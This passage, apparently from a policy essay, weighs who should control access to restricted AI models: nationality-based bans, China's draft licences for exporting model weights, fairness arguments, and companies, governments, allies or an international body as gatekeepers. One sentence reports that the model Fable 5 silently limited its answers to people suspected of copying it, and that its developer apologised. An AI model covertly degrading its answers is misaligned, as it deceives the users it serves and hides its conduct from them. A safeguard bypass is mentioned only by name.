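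Allies kept asking for something firmer. In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said Australia and the other Five Eyes countries should get priority access to the best American AI tools, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. David Wroe, of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, agreed that Australia wanted to be first in line but said he understood why the Americans were careful.

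China began to build a gate of its own. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring licences to export the weights of leading AI models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would cover a model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this level by 20 October.
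- It has at least two trillion weights. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures, such as performance, safety or how much people use it.

The third test is vague enough to cover many models. The draft exempts weights that are already public, so developers have a reason to publish their next models before the rule takes effect. The ministries seem to want to protect both trade secrets and state security, and it is unclear how strictly they would apply the rule. Some countries rely on Chinese open-weight models because they can't get restricted American ones. If the ministries refused many licences, these countries would depend on Beijing's permission as well as Washington's. They would keep any models they had already downloaded, but they might have to wait much longer for better ones.

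### Nationality as a stand-in for risk

Nationality carries some information about risk. An intelligence agency probably recruits mostly from its own citizens, and a government can compel companies on its territory to cooperate. Location also affects enforcement, since American police can arrest an extortionist in Ohio more easily than one in a country with no extradition treaty.

But the June order excluded people whom nobody had accused of being dangerous:

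- Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom may have worked on the safeguards at issue.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test those safeguards before the launch.
- Hospitals and software companies abroad that used the models to repair their own systems.

It would also have admitted people it should have stopped. The definition of a "foreign person" excludes American citizens, lawful residents, and companies incorporated in the United States. An American member of the extortion gang would have passed, and so might a foreign intelligence service that set up a company in Delaware or bought a stolen American login, which are probably the first methods a professional spy would try.

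A ban on foreign users can cut off far more honest people for each spy it stops when a model is public than when it is restricted to vetted customers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a million foreigners use a public model and 100 of them work for hostile intelligence agencies. Half of those 100 can get round a ban through a front company or a stolen account. The ban then stops 50 agents and cuts off 999,900 other people, or about 20,000 for each agent stopped. If a restricted model had 200 vetted foreign customers, two of them compromised, a ban that stopped both would cut off 99 honest customers for each compromised one.

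The second ratio is better, but a ban is also less necessary there. A company that has checked a customer's identity, staff and security knows far more about the risk than it could learn from a passport. For the public model, it knows little about anyone, often not even their nationality, which is why Anthropic had to switch Fable 5 off entirely. So nationality is easiest to use where companies already have better information.

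A list of restricted countries would address the stated fear more precisely than a ban on all foreigners. If officials were worried about military intelligence in China and Russia, they could have started by restricting users there, as the regulation they cited does. That would still exclude a doctor in Russia, and spies would still use addresses in other countries, but Canada and Kenya would have kept access.

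### What people are owed

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for their claim that everyone should benefit materially from advanced technology. These concern human rights, the good that technology could do, the luck of where people are born, the shared body of knowledge that inventors draw on, and the injustice of the world economy. Some are powerful but apply only to certain people or needs, while others apply to everyone but only for certain technologies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the arguments together support the claim in most cases.

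The argument from luck applies to the June order because most people get their nationality at birth. A rule that sorts people by passport favours those who were already advantaged. The human rights argument rests on basic needs, so it supports access for a hospital in Nairobi more strongly than for a Canadian law firm that wants better software. The US government restored access in almost the opposite order, starting with American organisations that run critical infrastructure.

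Even so, a claim to benefit from AI doesn't include a claim to the model, just as a right to clean water doesn't include a right to run the waterworks. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh separate the right to benefit from any right to decide how a technology is governed, and from the need to control its risks, though they think both probably matter too. The hospital benefits if it receives repaired software, a working scanner or a security service that keeps the gang out, whoever holds the weights.

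The claim comes closer to a claim to access when nothing else will deliver the benefit. A hospital with unusual software, for example, may get no help from repairs made for other people's programs. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write that in urgent cases, such as an epidemic, a person's need for a technology can override its owner's exclusive control. But the interest overridden there is the owner's interest in profit or secrecy. It doesn't follow that need also overrides the interests of patients on another continent whom the gang might attack with the same model.

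Those patients also have a claim, because human rights include a right not to suffer certain harms. The framework that supports sharing therefore also limits it. Many people think the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help, which would favour withholding the model whenever the two conflict.

One reply is that sharing a model usually exposes third parties to a risk, and societies accept some risks for the sake of benefits, as they do when they let people drive, so the size of the risk matters. If other models could already do what the Amazon technique unlocked, switching off Fable 5 protected third parties from almost nothing. Another reply is that when companies in a few rich countries develop systems that make attacks cheaper, and protect their own hospitals first, they leave everyone else facing a danger they helped to create. Withholding can then be more than a failure to help,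 and the companies may owe other countries protection, though not necessarily the model.

### Four possible gatekeepers

Someone has to weigh these claims, case by case, and each candidate has a different weakness.

| Gatekeeper | Security | Legitimacy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Sees accounts and requests, but may not recognise a foreign agent | Answers to its owners, and foreign customers can only leave | Seconds to block a request, days or weeks to vet a customer |
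| Its home government | Has intelligence and legal force, but may lack technical evidence | Answers to its own voters, not to the foreigners it excludes | Hours to stop access, weeks to restore it in June |
| A club of allies | Can pool intelligence and policing, though each member is another place for a leak | Speaks for its members, and poorer countries are mostly outside | Probably months to agree |
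| An international body | Might include the states whose spies it has to keep out | Broadest, if poorer countries have real votes | Probably years to set up |

The developer is best placed to spot misuse, and Anthropic built and tested a filter against the Amazon technique in less than three weeks. But a developer's interests affect its decisions in ways customers may not see. On 11 June, the day before the order, Anthropic apologised because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to people suspected of trying to copy the model. Ferren argues that allies won't adopt a model if its developer can secretly weaken it or Washington can switch it off without warning.

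The government can know things the company doesn't, such as which front companies a foreign intelligence service uses. But it also has aims other than safety. The Trump administration expects partners to help the United States win the AI race, and it can use access as a reward. In June, nobody outside the government could tell how much the decision was based on safety. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group, complained that no one knew how officials had picked the approved companies.

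A club of allies could meet Sharaf's request for common standards and exchange evidence that governments won't give to a company or a larger body. The G7's discussion of "trusted partners" suggested a similar approach. Membership would still be an indirect measure of risk, though a better one than nationality if members had to police misuse and secure their systems. Poor countries with weak institutions would again need help to qualify.

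An international body would give those countries a say, but few governments would let their rivals handle a powerful model or see how its safeguards fail. The body would probably also be slow, as the International Atomic Energy Agency was after India's nuclear test.

The company, a government, an independent reviewer and allied countries could each handle a different part of the decision. Only the company can block a suspicious request within seconds. An emergency order to withdraw a model has to come from a government, but it could lapse after about a week unless officials gave the company their evidence and the reviewer agreed. Allied countries could set common standards for restricted access and accept one another's checks on hospitals and banks.

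The international body could monitor access decisions without holding any models itself. Companies and governments could report to it which countries' applicants they admit, which they refuse and why, and it could hear complaints from those refused. It could not force a company to open an account, but a government whose hospitals kept failing the vetting could find out whether the reason was their security, their paperwork or their country.
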